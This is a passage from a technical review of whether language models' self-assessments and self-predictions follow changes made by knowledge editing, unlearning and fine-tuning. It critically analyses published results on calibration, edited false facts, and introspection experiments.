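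The fall from 0.594 to 0.553 is poor evidence for that conclusion. An accuracy of 0.035 on 200 questions means the model answered seven correctly, so the first AUROC depends on how those seven ranked against the other 193. Its standard error is about 0.11, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.82, and the model's ranking could have improved considerably or become much worse.

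The second AUROC is more informative. After the edit, the model answered 128 of the questions correctly and 72 incorrectly, and the standard error is only about 0.04. MEMIT had targeted all 200 facts, so the successes and failures had received similar exposure. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure only 55% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. If self-assessment followed the outcome of each edit, the successes should have scored clearly higher. Even a higher AUROC would have needed checking against the scores from before the edit, because edits may fail more often on questions that already had low scores.

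Self-assessment scores could still have changed overall in response to the edit. If the average score on the edited questions rose from 0.2 to 0.7, but by the same amount for successes and failures, the AUROC would stay near 0.5. Fu and colleagues do not report the average score before and after the edit, and they do not name the model.

They also don't say whether the edits were true. The zsRE dataset includes both true and false answers, and researchers have used either kind as the target. The low starting accuracy fits either kind, because unedited models often miss the true answers too. If the 200 targets were false, the "accuracy" of 0.640 would measure how often the model's answers matched the edits, and the AUROC would show whether its self-assessment followed those matches rather than correctness.

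On the other questions, AUROC fell by 0.017, about one standard error for a single AUROC of this size. The comparison is more precise than that standard error suggests because both AUROCs use the same 1,000 questions. A small side effect is plausible, but it is much smaller than the falls after fine-tuning.

### Underconfident about false answers

A larger body of evidence concerns the probabilities that edited models give to their answers. *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models* (Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) tested base and chat-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, ten models in all, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models were edited with ROME, MEND and IKE. MEND uses a small trained network to turn an ordinary training step into an edit, while IKE leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt.

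Each edit was meant to make the model state something false, such as that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria. In that example, the researchers counted "United States of America" as correct before the edit and "Syria" after it. They tested each fact with the wording used for the edit and with a rephrased version. They measured confidence as the probability of the answer, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

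Their measure of over- or underconfidence is a calibration error that keeps the sign of each bin's gap, weighted by the bin's share of the answers:

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\big) = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}.$$

The bins cancel out, so adding the accuracy to this score recovers the mean confidence, which Hasegawa and colleagues do not list. These are the results for the base version of Llama 3 8B on the rephrased questions of one dataset, with the mean confidence worked out in this way:

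| | Answers counted as correct | Confidence minus accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 25.0% | −0.123 | 0.127 |
| ROME | 69.0% | −0.143 | 0.547 |
| MEND | 28.0% | +0.034 | 0.314 |
| IKE | 85.3% | −0.108 | 0.745 |

Hasegawa and colleagues emphasise the negative scores. With ROME, the score on these rephrased questions fell in all ten models and ended below zero in nine. They attribute this to the editor stopping once the new answer is clearly more probable than the alternatives, even if its probability is still below the rate of success. The calibration error, which ignores the direction of the gap, is more favourable for the original wording. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 0.141 to 0.048 after ROME on the wording used for the edit, but rose from 0.127 to 0.143 on the rephrased questions.

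The word "underconfidence" can mislead here, because it describes confidence relative to agreement with the edit. ROME more than quadrupled Llama 3's mean confidence while teaching it false answers. The same calculation gives a rise for all ten models, to between 0.36 and 0.56. Measured against the truth, the edited models were badly overconfident. So the probability of an answer follows the strength of what the editor wrote into the model, and these data contain no sign that it distinguishes true from false. (They couldn't show this conclusively, as there were no true edits for comparison.)

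These measurements are of answer probabilities, which can differ from a model's self-assessment. A model that is certain of a fact may still divide its probability among several wordings of it, and a model that gives "Syria" a probability of 0.55 may say "yes" or "no" when asked whether it can answer correctly. A self-assessment could still draw on answer probabilities, among other signals. If it draws mainly on them, it should rise after a false fact is successfully edited into the model.

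### A choice between the old answer and the new

In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) test edited models with what they call a self-assessment multiple-choice question. They show the model a question, the answer it gave before the edit and the answer the editor wrote in, and ask it to pick one of the two answers based on its own knowledge. In a second version, the model can also choose "I am uncertain / not sure". Despite the test's name, the model chooses between answers it is shown rather than estimating its chance of being right.

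The test still matters for self-assessment because it can reveal an old answer that the edit failed to displace. The researchers edited 1,000 zsRE facts in Llama 3 8B Instruct using three methods (AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit). They wrote in true answers, replaced them with false ones, then restored the true ones. The first column shows how often the model's free answer matched the true target after the first round. The other columns show how often the model chose the most recently written answer in the multiple-choice test.

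| Editor | Free answer, round 1 | Choice, round 1 (true) | Choice, round 2 (false) | Choice, round 3 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 33.7% | | |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% | 8.4% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% | 8.0% | 34.2% |

After being edited with RLEdit, the model gave the new answer 72.5% of the time when answering freely, but chose it only 41.9% of the time when the old answer was also an option. Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance and infer that the edit never replaced the old memory. If the model predicts a low chance of being correct after such an edit, that might reflect the conflict between the two answers, even if the new one is true and the model would give it when asked.

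The three rounds also come close to the comparison this question needs, between true and false edits. With all three editors, the model chose the false answer in round 2 less often than it had chosen the true answer in round 1. For AlphaEdit, the falsehood of the answers probably doesn't explain the drop, because restoring the true answers in round 3 barely raised the rate at which the model chose the edited answer. Repeated editing of the same facts seems to have caused the drop. For RLEdit and UltraEdit, the true answers did recover, but they had an advantage over the false ones because the model had already learned them once and had chosen them a third of the time even before editing. A fairer test would give half the questions a true edit and the other half a false one, both in the first round.

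The second version of the test adds an "uncertain" option, which is the closest thing to a report of ignorance. After editing with RLEdit or UltraEdit, the model chose "uncertain" much more often than before. This is hard to interpret because the format of the test also has a large effect. Averaged over several wordings, the unedited model chose the true answer about 40% of the time with two options and about 50% of the time with "uncertain" added, even though an extra option would be expected to lower that share. Differences of a few points between editors therefore mean little.

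Context can also undo an edit. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) describes conversations in which edited models gave the new answer at first. In 38% of the samples, the model later denied that answer and returned to the original one, and in another 22% it denied the new answer and settled on neither. One model had been edited to say that Richard Dawkins wrote *Misery*, and gave confused answers when the conversation turned to his work as a biologist. A request for self-assessment is also context, so a researcher needs to ask for the answer both in a fresh conversation and directly after the self-assessment to find out which answer the score should match.

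### How steady the edited answer is

If an edit leaves two answers competing, the model's replies should vary more. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this after single edits in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*. They wrote several paraphrases of each question and sampled several replies to each one. Their uncertainty score averages how much replies to the same wording differ and how much their meaning shifts between wordings. For ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, uncertainty rose by 12% to 86% in every combination of model and dataset.

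Two of their datasets, one of recently changed facts and one of false statements, allow another rough comparison of true and false edits.

| Model | Editor | Rise, recent facts | Rise, false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | 12% | 43% |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 22% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ROME | 17% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MEMIT | 12% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlphaEdit | 15% | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B | ROME | 58% | 47% |
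| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 55% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 49% | 24% |

In Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, false statements made the replies much less steady than recent facts did, as one would expect if false statements conflict with more of what the model already knows. The order was reversed in Llama 3, including with four other methods that the researchers tried on that model. The two datasets contain different questions, so something other than truth may explain either pattern. The figures are also percentages of the uncertainty before the edit, which exaggerates the rise where the model was steady to begin with. Whatever the cause, unsteady replies are not a dependable sign that an edit was false.

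This measure involves no self-prediction, since an outside program compares the replies, but it allows a prediction about self-assessment. If a model's self-assessment score depends on how consistent its output is, even a true edit could lower the score on a question that the model had previously answered consistently but wrongly. If the score depends instead on the answer probabilities that Hasegawa and colleagues measured, the same edit could raise it. An experiment would have to record both signals alongside the self-assessment to find out which one it follows.

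### A thousand edits in a row

Editors are often judged by whether the target fact changed and whether unrelated answers stayed the same. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, looked for damage that these checks would miss. He made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then tested it on 174 facts that he had not edited and that the original model had answered correctly and confidently. Before each question he put a short passage that either agreed with the model's remembered answer or asserted a different one. He then computed

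$$M = \log P(\text{other answer}) - \log P(\text{remembered answer}),$$

where both probabilities depend on the passage and the question. A large positive value means that the model strongly favours the other answer, and a large negative one that it keeps to its memory.

A reliable model should be right when this margin is large in either direction. Anand sorted the questions by the size of the margin and averaged the error rates among the most confident 10%, 20% and so on. This average rose by 0.107 after 1,000 edits with a gently tuned low-rank adapter, although the model's score on the MMLU exam was 0.6275 before and after. Among the most confident quarter of its decisions, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. Random weight changes of the same size raised the average error by only 0.005.

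The damage doesn't look like a general loss of ability. MEMIT raised the average error by 0.102 and left the exam score at 0.605, while random changes severe enough to cut the exam score to 0.3725 raised the error by 0.088. The adapter also tripled perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text), from 9.8 to 29. But the most severe random changes had nearly the same effect on perplexity and harmed the margins slightly less.

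Anand shows that a long series of edits can spoil a confidence signal on untouched questions while the answers to those questions and the model's exam scores look healthy. The signal is a margin that compares two answers when a passage is present, and Anand did not ask the models to predict anything about themselves. The result matters for experiments on whether self-predictions track changes in knowledge, because they compare changed questions with untouched ones. If the edits affected both groups equally, the comparison would still be fair, but a small effect would be much harder to detect. Making only a few edits at a time and restoring the original weights between runs would avoid the problem.

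Some popular editing settings severely damage the model. Three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tried scored no better than chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits, even though the edited facts passed the standard test every time. Self-assessments from such a model would be meaningless. An edit can also change other facts without destroying the model. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) edited facts at different levels of a hierarchy and found that changes to broad concepts altered related facts that should have stayed the same. Comparison questions therefore need to be far enough from the edited fact to avoid these effects, which conflicts somewhat with the need to match them closely on topic.

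### What should happen when a model forgets

Unlearning removes knowledge, so it offers the opposite test. Ideally, the model's self-assessment would fall on the forgotten questions and stay the same on all others, including those about similar subjects. How far it should fall depends on how accurately the model can still answer the forgotten questions. For example, the TOFU benchmark contains questions about invented authors, including which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes in. The answer is English, which a model that had never encountered this author might guess quite often, so the ideal self-assessment score after forgetting would be well above zero.

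Luo and colleagues found that unlearning tends to have the opposite problem from editing, because the model often still knows facts that depend on the one it was meant to forget. This narrow loss is convenient for a self-assessment experiment because it leaves nearby questions available for comparison. However, it is difficult to establish that the model has lost the targeted answer at all.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) shows that the usual measures of forgetting were misleading on the Hsiao Yun-Hwa question. After training, the score based on the probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and the word overlap with that answer had fallen from 1.00 to 0.20. Both drops suggest that the model had forgotten the fact, but it still answered correctly that she mainly writes in English. The training had suppressed the original sentence without removing the fact.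 A self-assessment that stayed high on this question would therefore be accurate, but a researcher who relied on the two scores would conclude that it had failed to follow a change in what the model knows.

Suppressed knowledge may also return when someone asks in another way. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a model trained to forget in English passed the benchmark's test of forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, but failed it in Hindi written in its own script. Training in Hindi transferred even less consistently to other languages. Researchers therefore have to use the same wording and language when they ask for the self-assessment and the answer. They could also use the difference between scripts as a test, because a self-assessment that follows correctness should fall only in the script in which the model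 can no longer answer. They would need scores in both scripts from before the unlearning, since models may be less confident in one of them.

### Refusals and broken output

Some unlearning methods train the model to reply "I don't know" to the questions in the forget set. When later asked whether it can answer one of these questions, the model may say "no" only because it has learned to refuse questions about a particular subject, such as Hsiao Yun-Hwa. It would then say "no" even if it still knew the fact, so the answer isn't good evidence that its predictions follow changes in what it knows. Training a model to say "yes" to newly taught questions causes the same problem in reverse.

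The usual grading rule marks a refusal as incorrect, so a model's low prediction of its own correctness counts as accurate even if it could have answered correctly. To separate a trained habit of refusing from a response to lost knowledge, a researcher could train the model to refuse questions about one group of facts and remove another group without any refusals in the training data. A multiple-choice test without an option to refuse would show which facts the model can still recognise. If the model's predictions of its own correctness fall equally for both groups but it still recognises the first group's facts, the habit is enough to explain the fall in that group, and only the second group could provide evidence that the predictions follow changes in knowledge.

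At the other extreme, unlearning can leave a model unable to write sensible sentences. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* describes a model that repeated the word "always" after training that only made the text to be forgotten less probable. The model scored close to zero on measures of remembered text, which counts as successful unlearning. In a similar example from *ReLearn* (2025), an unlearned model was asked how fans could contact a certain Priya Gupta and produced "at at." instead of a fluent answer that left out her email address.

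A broken model will still produce a self-assessment if the researcher reads it from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.00002 and "no" 0.00001, with nearly all the rest on "always". Dividing the probability of "yes" by the sum of the two gives a score of 0.67, which looks fairly confident. To catch this, researchers can report the combined probability of "yes" and "no", along with accuracy and self-assessment on questions the model should still be able to answer. If these also fall sharply, the low scores on forgotten questions mainly reflect general damage to the model rather than forgetting.

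No published study seems to ask an unlearned model to predict its own correctness. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) defines the "confidence" reported in unlearning work as the probability the model gives to the target answer, adjusted for length. A related measure, the truth ratio, compares the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers to the same question. Researchers need to know the right answer to calculate either measure, whereas a model has to assess itself without being given that answer.

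These measures show that unlearning can make a particular answer much less probable, and the Hsiao Yun-Hwa case shows that the model may still state the fact in other words. Neither can show whether the model would predict its new failures. After unlearning, a model could give the right answer a tiny probability and a wrong one a very high probability, as with the 7% pay rise for NHS Scotland staff. Its confidence as the survey defines it would then be low, but a self-assessment based on the probability of its own answer would be high.

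TOFU would suit the missing experiment. The authors it describes are invented, so a researcher can fine-tune one copy of a model on all of them and another copy on only those it is meant to remember. The second copy was never trained on the authors that the first must unlearn, so its self-assessments on them provide a standard for the first copy after unlearning. They would also show how confident a model is about a plausible name it has never seen. Without the second copy, a researcher could easily mistake that confidence for a trace of the forgotten facts.

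## Changing how a model answers and asking it to predict itself

A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris could predict its own answer perfectly and still misjudge whether that answer is correct. When asked for the first letter of the city it would name, it should say "P". Whether that prediction is right depends only on which city the model names, not on where the tower is.

A model with weights $\theta$ answers a question $q$ with $a_\theta(q)$, and the true answer is $t(q)$. A prediction about behaviour concerns some property of the model's answer, $h(a_\theta(q))$, such as its first letter, whereas correctness, $Y_\theta(q)$, depends on whether $a_\theta(q)$ matches $t(q)$. A model can work out $h$ from its own answer. To work out $Y$ it also needs the true answer, which it would normally have given if it had it. Predicting behaviour is therefore easier, and researchers also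 have better evidence that these predictions follow a change in the weights, starting with an experiment in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024).

### Training a model to predict its answers

The researchers give a model a short prompt, such as a list of animals to continue, and record its answer. In a separate conversation, they ask the model what the second character of its output would be if it received this prompt. If it answered "horse", the correct prediction is "o". They ask for a property of the answer, not the whole answer, because the model could produce the whole answer by ignoring the words around the prompt. The model has to reply without writing out any reasoning.

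Other properties include the first word, whether a number is even, whether a multiple-choice answer is one of two given options, and whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two actions. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B to predict such properties of their own answers, using about 30,000 examples from six datasets. They tested the same properties on six other datasets. For example, a model might learn to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions and be tested on the second character of its answers in a dataset about animals.

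Before training, no model predicted itself much better than a baseline that always gives the most common value for each type of question, whatever the prompt. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%.

### Changing the answers

Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned the trained GPT-4o on 1,000 prompts with answers written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This data contained no questions about what the model would say. The fine-tuning also changed GPT-4o's answers to other prompts, and the researchers compared its predictions on those prompts with both its old and its new answers. On average, the predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. A prediction can't match both if the property has changed, so about 43% matched neither. These are the results that Binder and colleagues give for individual properties:

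| Property | Matches old behaviour | Matches new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 22.5% | 43.6% |
| Second character | 23.7% | 33.8% |
| Third character | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Ethical stance | 24.0% | 76.0% |
| Among given options | 33.6% | 66.4% |

The new-behaviour figures in these rows average 48.9%, so other properties, on which the model did worse, must count heavily towards the overall figure of 35.4%.

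The two largest gaps are weaker evidence of self-prediction than their size suggests. Both properties have only two values, so the old and new figures must add up to 100%, and a general shift in the model's replies could produce a large gap. Suppose 76% of the changed answers went from the wealth-seeking option to the other one. A model that now says "no" whenever it is asked if it would choose the wealth-seeking option would match the new behaviour 76% of the time and the old behaviour 24%.

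Binder and colleagues checked whether the model had only become more predictable. They chose test prompts for which guessing the most common value worked equally well for the old and new behaviour, and the predictions still matched the new behaviour better. But those baselines are already equal in the invented example, where "yes" would have been right 76% of the time before the change and "no" 76% of the time after it. The first-word result is better evidence because there are many possible first words.

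GPT-4 gave similar results and GPT-3.5 gave weak ones. But with more than 1,000 examples of Claude's answers, the models lost their ability to predict themselves, much as self-assessment deteriorated when Fu and colleagues taught models new facts. Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would help.

A useful control would compare the new answers with the predictions GPT-4o made before its behaviour changed. About half of those predictions were wrong, and some of the wrong ones may have matched the later behaviour by chance. Guo and colleagues included a control of this kind in their experiments on hints. While training Qwen3-8B to predict how removing a hint would change its answers, they also taught it arbitrary answers to nonsense questions. It then predicted the effect of removing hints from those questions with 90.5% accuracy, although it had not been trained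 to make such predictions about them. A copy that had not learned the nonsense answers predicted the first model's behaviour only at chance level.

They also mixed in more ordinary data, such as chat logs, empathetic dialogue or refusals of harmful requests. In each case the model predicted its new behaviour better than a copy trained without the extra data could. But they trained the model to predict itself while its behaviour was changing, whereas Binder and colleagues finished that training beforehand. Only Binder and colleagues' design therefore tests whether an existing skill at self-prediction survives a later change in behaviour.

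### A second model with the same evidence

A model might predict itself well just because its training examples show how it usually answers. To test this, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same examples of the first one's behaviour. If the examples are enough, both models should predict the first one's answers equally well.

| Model to predict | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other |
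|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model was the best predictor of its own behaviour, so the result can't be due to one model being better at prediction in general. More data didn't close the gap. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points over the models trained to predict it.

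The models also seemed able to predict the probabilities of answers they gave only some of the time. If a model continues the list of animals with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character with a probability of 70%. Training had used only the most probable answer to each prompt, so it gave no information about the alternatives. Yet the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities for the second character fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points after training. When another model was trained on Llama's answers to predict the same probabilities, the gap was still 21.3 points.

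The comparison may be a little unfair to GPT-4o, the outsider, because the questions always address the model as "you" and it has to learn that "your output" means Llama's output. Binder and colleagues expect tens of thousands of examples to be enough for it to learn this, and early experiments supported this expectation.

A more serious problem is that GPT-4o may predict Llama badly simply because the two models answer differently. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) asked models which of two words better continues a text and compared their replies with the probabilities they gave each word. A model's replies matched the probabilities of similar models well, and matched its own no better. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models explained themselves better than other models could,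 even more capable ones, but accuracy still rose with the similarity between the explaining model and the one being explained. The behaviour-change experiment is a stricter test in this respect, because the old and new versions of GPT-4o differ only by a short round of fine-tuning.

### Where self-prediction fails

Models trained this way did no better than the baseline at predicting the length of a reply, the main character of a story they would write, or whether a film review would be positive. They could predict whether they would change their answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", but they were no better at this than other models predicting them. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

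The training also transferred poorly to other kinds of self-knowledge. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, the trained GPT-4o scored 0.48, while a version trained on similar tasks without self-prediction scored 0.49. The self-prediction training clearly raised the score on one part of the test, from 0.26 to 0.41, but that part asks models to predict their own tokens, which is very close to what the training taught.

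### Whether simulation counts as self-knowledge

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. When asked to predict the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount", a model would first compute "Fuji", as it would for the plain prompt, and then extract the "u" in later layers. This would explain why the method works for short answers and fails for stories, which a model can't compute in a single pass.

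Guo and colleagues found some support for this kind of shared computation. They copied activations, one position in the network at a time, between pairs of prompts that produced different answers, and measured how far each copy moved the model's answer and how far it moved the model's report about the effect of the hint. The two effects correlated at 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in a model trained without a penalty for changing its behaviour. That model's reports fitted its old behaviour better than its new one.

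Even if simulation is the right explanation, and the models are only answering the same question twice, they may still have some self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues accept that simulation uses something an outsider lacks, but it falls short of introspection in their strong sense. They also describe a philosophical view on which people answer "do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true. Similarly, someone who wonders whether they would accept a cup of tea will probably just consider whether they want one. This is a good way to find out, and it doesn't require them to inspect their own mental processes.

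Simulation is therefore an alternative to the claim that models monitor their own processing, but it still describes how a model could know what it would say. It also provides what is needed for tracking changes in what the model knows, because the simulated answer comes from the current weights and changes when they do. However, simulation supplies only the answer and perhaps how strongly the model favours it over the alternatives.

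### Results on newer models

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested 11 models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, without any training in self-prediction. Their benchmark has four tasks:

- predicting a particular word of the model's own reply
- predicting, without reasoning, how it would settle an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length
- identifying which of several paraphrased prompts led to a reply it had written
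- writing clues from which a fresh copy of the model can guess a secret word

Models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, with a p-value of 0.021. That is weaker evidence than Binder and colleagues had, and the advantage may depend on the task. The table of scores has a row for "self introspection" alongside rows for ten of the models. If that row averages the models' predictions of themselves, and each model's row shows how well it predicts the whole group, then self-prediction scored 2 percentage points higher on the word task and 6 higher on the dilemmas, but 4 lower on paraphrases and 1 lower on clues.

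The dilemma task matters because a model can't simulate a long chain of reasoning in one pass. GPT-5.2's predictions of its reasoned choice were much closer to that choice than its immediate answers were. But KL divergence, which measures this closeness, heavily penalises misplaced confidence. Suppose the model gives option A a probability of 0.60 after reasoning and 0.95 immediately. The immediate answer has a divergence of 0.56, while a prediction of 0.50 would have a divergence of only 0.02. A model could therefore do well by becoming less certain whenever someone asks about its future reasoning, without knowing where that reasoning would lead.

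Naphade and colleagues also ran a small behaviour-change experiment in which they trained Qwen3-8B on 500 prompts to produce a randomly chosen label as the first or second word of its reply, then asked it what that word would be. Its accuracy rose, although it had never seen such questions in training. This design improves on using Claude's answers because the wording of a prompt could not reveal a random label. However, they restricted the model's output to the 50 possible labels, so it could have succeeded by producing the label it had learned for a prompt, regardless of what the question asked. Asking which word a different model would produce would help to test this.

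Other recent results conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped outside models predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families did, even when those models were stronger. But *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) found that models were no better than other models at judging how randomly they had chosen a sentence's words. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' predictions about themselves across nine behavioural tests were no more accurate than their answers about a generic AI agent, and frontier models did no better.

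*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a failed replication. They looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and tested which changes to the prompt removed it. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 when the function's parameters were named "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min". They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour, and also trained each to predict the other's. Both models improved, but neither predicted itself better than the other predicted it.

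The size of the models may matter, as Binder and colleagues also found little advantage in their weakest one. The task probably matters too, because models differ a lot in which animal they name next, while misleading parameter names are likely to confuse many of them in similar ways. This can't be the whole explanation, since *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found an advantage for self-prediction even when models predicted the effects of removing part of a prompt.

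### From predicting an answer to predicting that it is right

In early experiments by Binder and colleagues, most models failed to beat the baseline at predicting whether their own answers would be correct. The researchers suggest that correctness, like some other properties they tried, requires a model to simulate too many tokens at once. That explanation fits long answers such as stories and reviews, but not their example for correctness, a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer. If the models could simulate that letter, the difficulty must have been in judging whether it was correct.

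A model cannot make that judgment through simulation alone. To check a simulated answer, it would compare the answer with its best guess at the truth, which is usually the same, so it would predict success on every question. Binder and colleagues propose that a model could convert the probability of its simulated answer into a level of confidence. This might work well for ordinary questions, where more probable answers tend to be right more often. It would fail after a convincing false edit because, as Hasegawa and colleagues found, such edits make the wrong answer much more probable.

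The evidence about how models predict their own behaviour therefore applies only partly to how they predict their own correctness. A newly learned answer can affect replies to questions that never appeared in training, so self-assessment could plausibly rise when a model learns an answer. The evidence gives little reason to expect self-assessment to fall when a wrong answer replaces a right one. GPT-4o and Llama also predicted their own answers far better than they predicted each other's, whereas in Xiao and colleagues' comparison, models had only a tiny advantage in predicting their own correctness.

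Experiments that change a model's knowledge could test how well it predicts both its answers and their correctness on the same questions. After teaching a model that Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola, a researcher could ask it for the first letter of the name it would give for her husband and the probability that its answer would be correct. If it predicts "H" but the probability hasn't changed, the model can use the new answer when predicting itself, and the problem lies in how it judges that answer. If it can't predict the letter either, the new fact may not affect its answers to questions about its own behaviour at all.

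## Training self-assessment to follow the model

Suppose a model has learned that Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola, but still gives a question about their marriage a self-assessment of 0.30. Its activations may contain a signal that separates this question from those it can't answer, but the later layers that produce "yes" or "no" don't use it. In that case, a little training on self-assessment should be enough to connect the signal to the "yes" or "no". If there is no such signal, the training can only teach the model a better rule for predicting correctness from the question itself.

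### The case for lost expression

In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a fine-tuned model keeps the signal but no longer expresses it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, which made it worse at declining questions that have no answer. They then trained it on examples of saying "I don't know", and this ability, which they call honesty, recovered substantially within 60 training steps. They reason that such a quick recovery suggests the model had never lost its awareness of what it knows.

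Their other evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers trained on the original model's activations to separate answerable from unanswerable questions in FalseQA, a benchmark of questions with false premises. When they applied these probes to the fine-tuned model without retraining them, the AUROC stayed high.

This led to a repair that restores the original values of weights that matter for honesty but not for the new task, then adjusts those weights to fit the rest of the network. It used 256 examples and changed 20% of the parameters. Across five benchmarks, the average gap between the model's refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions grew from 31 to 43 percentage points.

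On FalseQA itself, however, the gap shrank from 23 to 18 points. The F1 score, which combines the share of refusals that are justified with the share of unanswerable questions refused, still rose from 57% to 68%. If half of the benchmark's questions are unanswerable, the repaired model must have refused about 89% of the unanswerable questions and 71% of the answerable ones, and refusing everything would give an F1 of 67%. The improvement on this benchmark therefore looks mostly like a general rise in refusals, which may also account for part of the recovery in 60 steps.

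### Why a stable classifier doesn't show tracking

A question with a false premise, such as "Why do spoons hibernate?", has no answer, whatever a model has learned. As with SelfAware, each label depends only on the question. A classifier that detects false premises from the model's activations should therefore work as well after fine-tuning as before. Its success shows that fine-tuning left the model's processing of questions largely intact, but it doesn't show whether the activations reflect which facts the model has gained or lost.

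In a test of tracking, stable probe scores on questions the model has just learned to answer would be a bad sign. A better experiment would train the probe to predict the original model's correctness, apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned model, and focus on questions where the correctness of the model's answer had changed. If the probe's scores moved in the right direction, and by more than on comparison questions, the information about correctness would have remained after fine-tuning in a form the probe could use.

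Shi and colleagues also needed to give the same 60 steps of training to a model that had never learned to decline questions. If that model improved just as quickly, the speed would show that the skill is easy to learn and would not be evidence that it had survived.

In other tasks, a model's activations can contain information that its answers don't reflect. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes of the activations could tell whether a human or an AI had written a German text, but the models' answers could not, and often ranked the texts in reverse. Post-training made these answers worse on average. But when the models judged whether statements containing negations were true, post-training corrected the answers of several models whose activations had already separated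 true from false almost perfectly.

These labels also belong to the text, so the results suggest that lost expression could occur in self-assessment but don't show that it does. A short repair can also make some judgements worse. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training, its judgements of newspaper and textbook passages improved, but its judgements of chat messages became inverted.

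### One adapter for many versions of a model

Fu and colleagues designed a remedy with labels that do change with the model. While teaching it new facts by their gentler method, which trains only the corrected words of an answer, they save checkpoints numbered 0 to $T$. They put every training question to each checkpoint and grade the answers. They then freeze the checkpoints and train one additional low-rank adapter, $\varphi$, which has to predict the results of whichever checkpoint it is attached to. Its loss is

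$$L(\varphi) = -\frac{1}{|Q|(T+1)}\sum_{q \in Q}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big[Y_t(q)\ln J_{t,\varphi}(q) + \big(1-Y_t(q)\big)\ln\big(1-J_{t,\varphi}(q)\big)\Big],$$

where $Q$ is the set of training questions, $Y_t(q)$ is 1 if checkpoint $t$ answers $q$ correctly and 0 if not, and $J_{t,\varphi}(q)$ is the self-assessment with the adapter attached to that checkpoint. The prompt is always the same, so only the checkpoint's weights can indicate which label applies.

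Suppose a model gets a question wrong at the first two of five checkpoints and right at the last three. A rule that depends only on the question must give the same score at all five. The best such score is 0.6, the fraction of checkpoints at which the model is right, for the same reason that Kadavath and colleagues' duplicated labels led to the success rate. Its average loss is 0.67. A model that rates its chance of being right at 0.05 for the first two checkpoints and 0.95 for the others has an average loss of 0.05. No question-only rule can match this on a question whose label changes, however many features of the question it uses.

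### What else would fit the labels

The labels in this experiment mostly change in one direction. The gentler training taught the model most of the answers it had been missing, so a question with a changing label usually went from wrong to right. The adapter could therefore combine the question's apparent difficulty with some sign in the activations of how much training the model has had:

$$J_{t,\varphi}(q) = \sigma\big(a(q) + b\,s_t\big).$$

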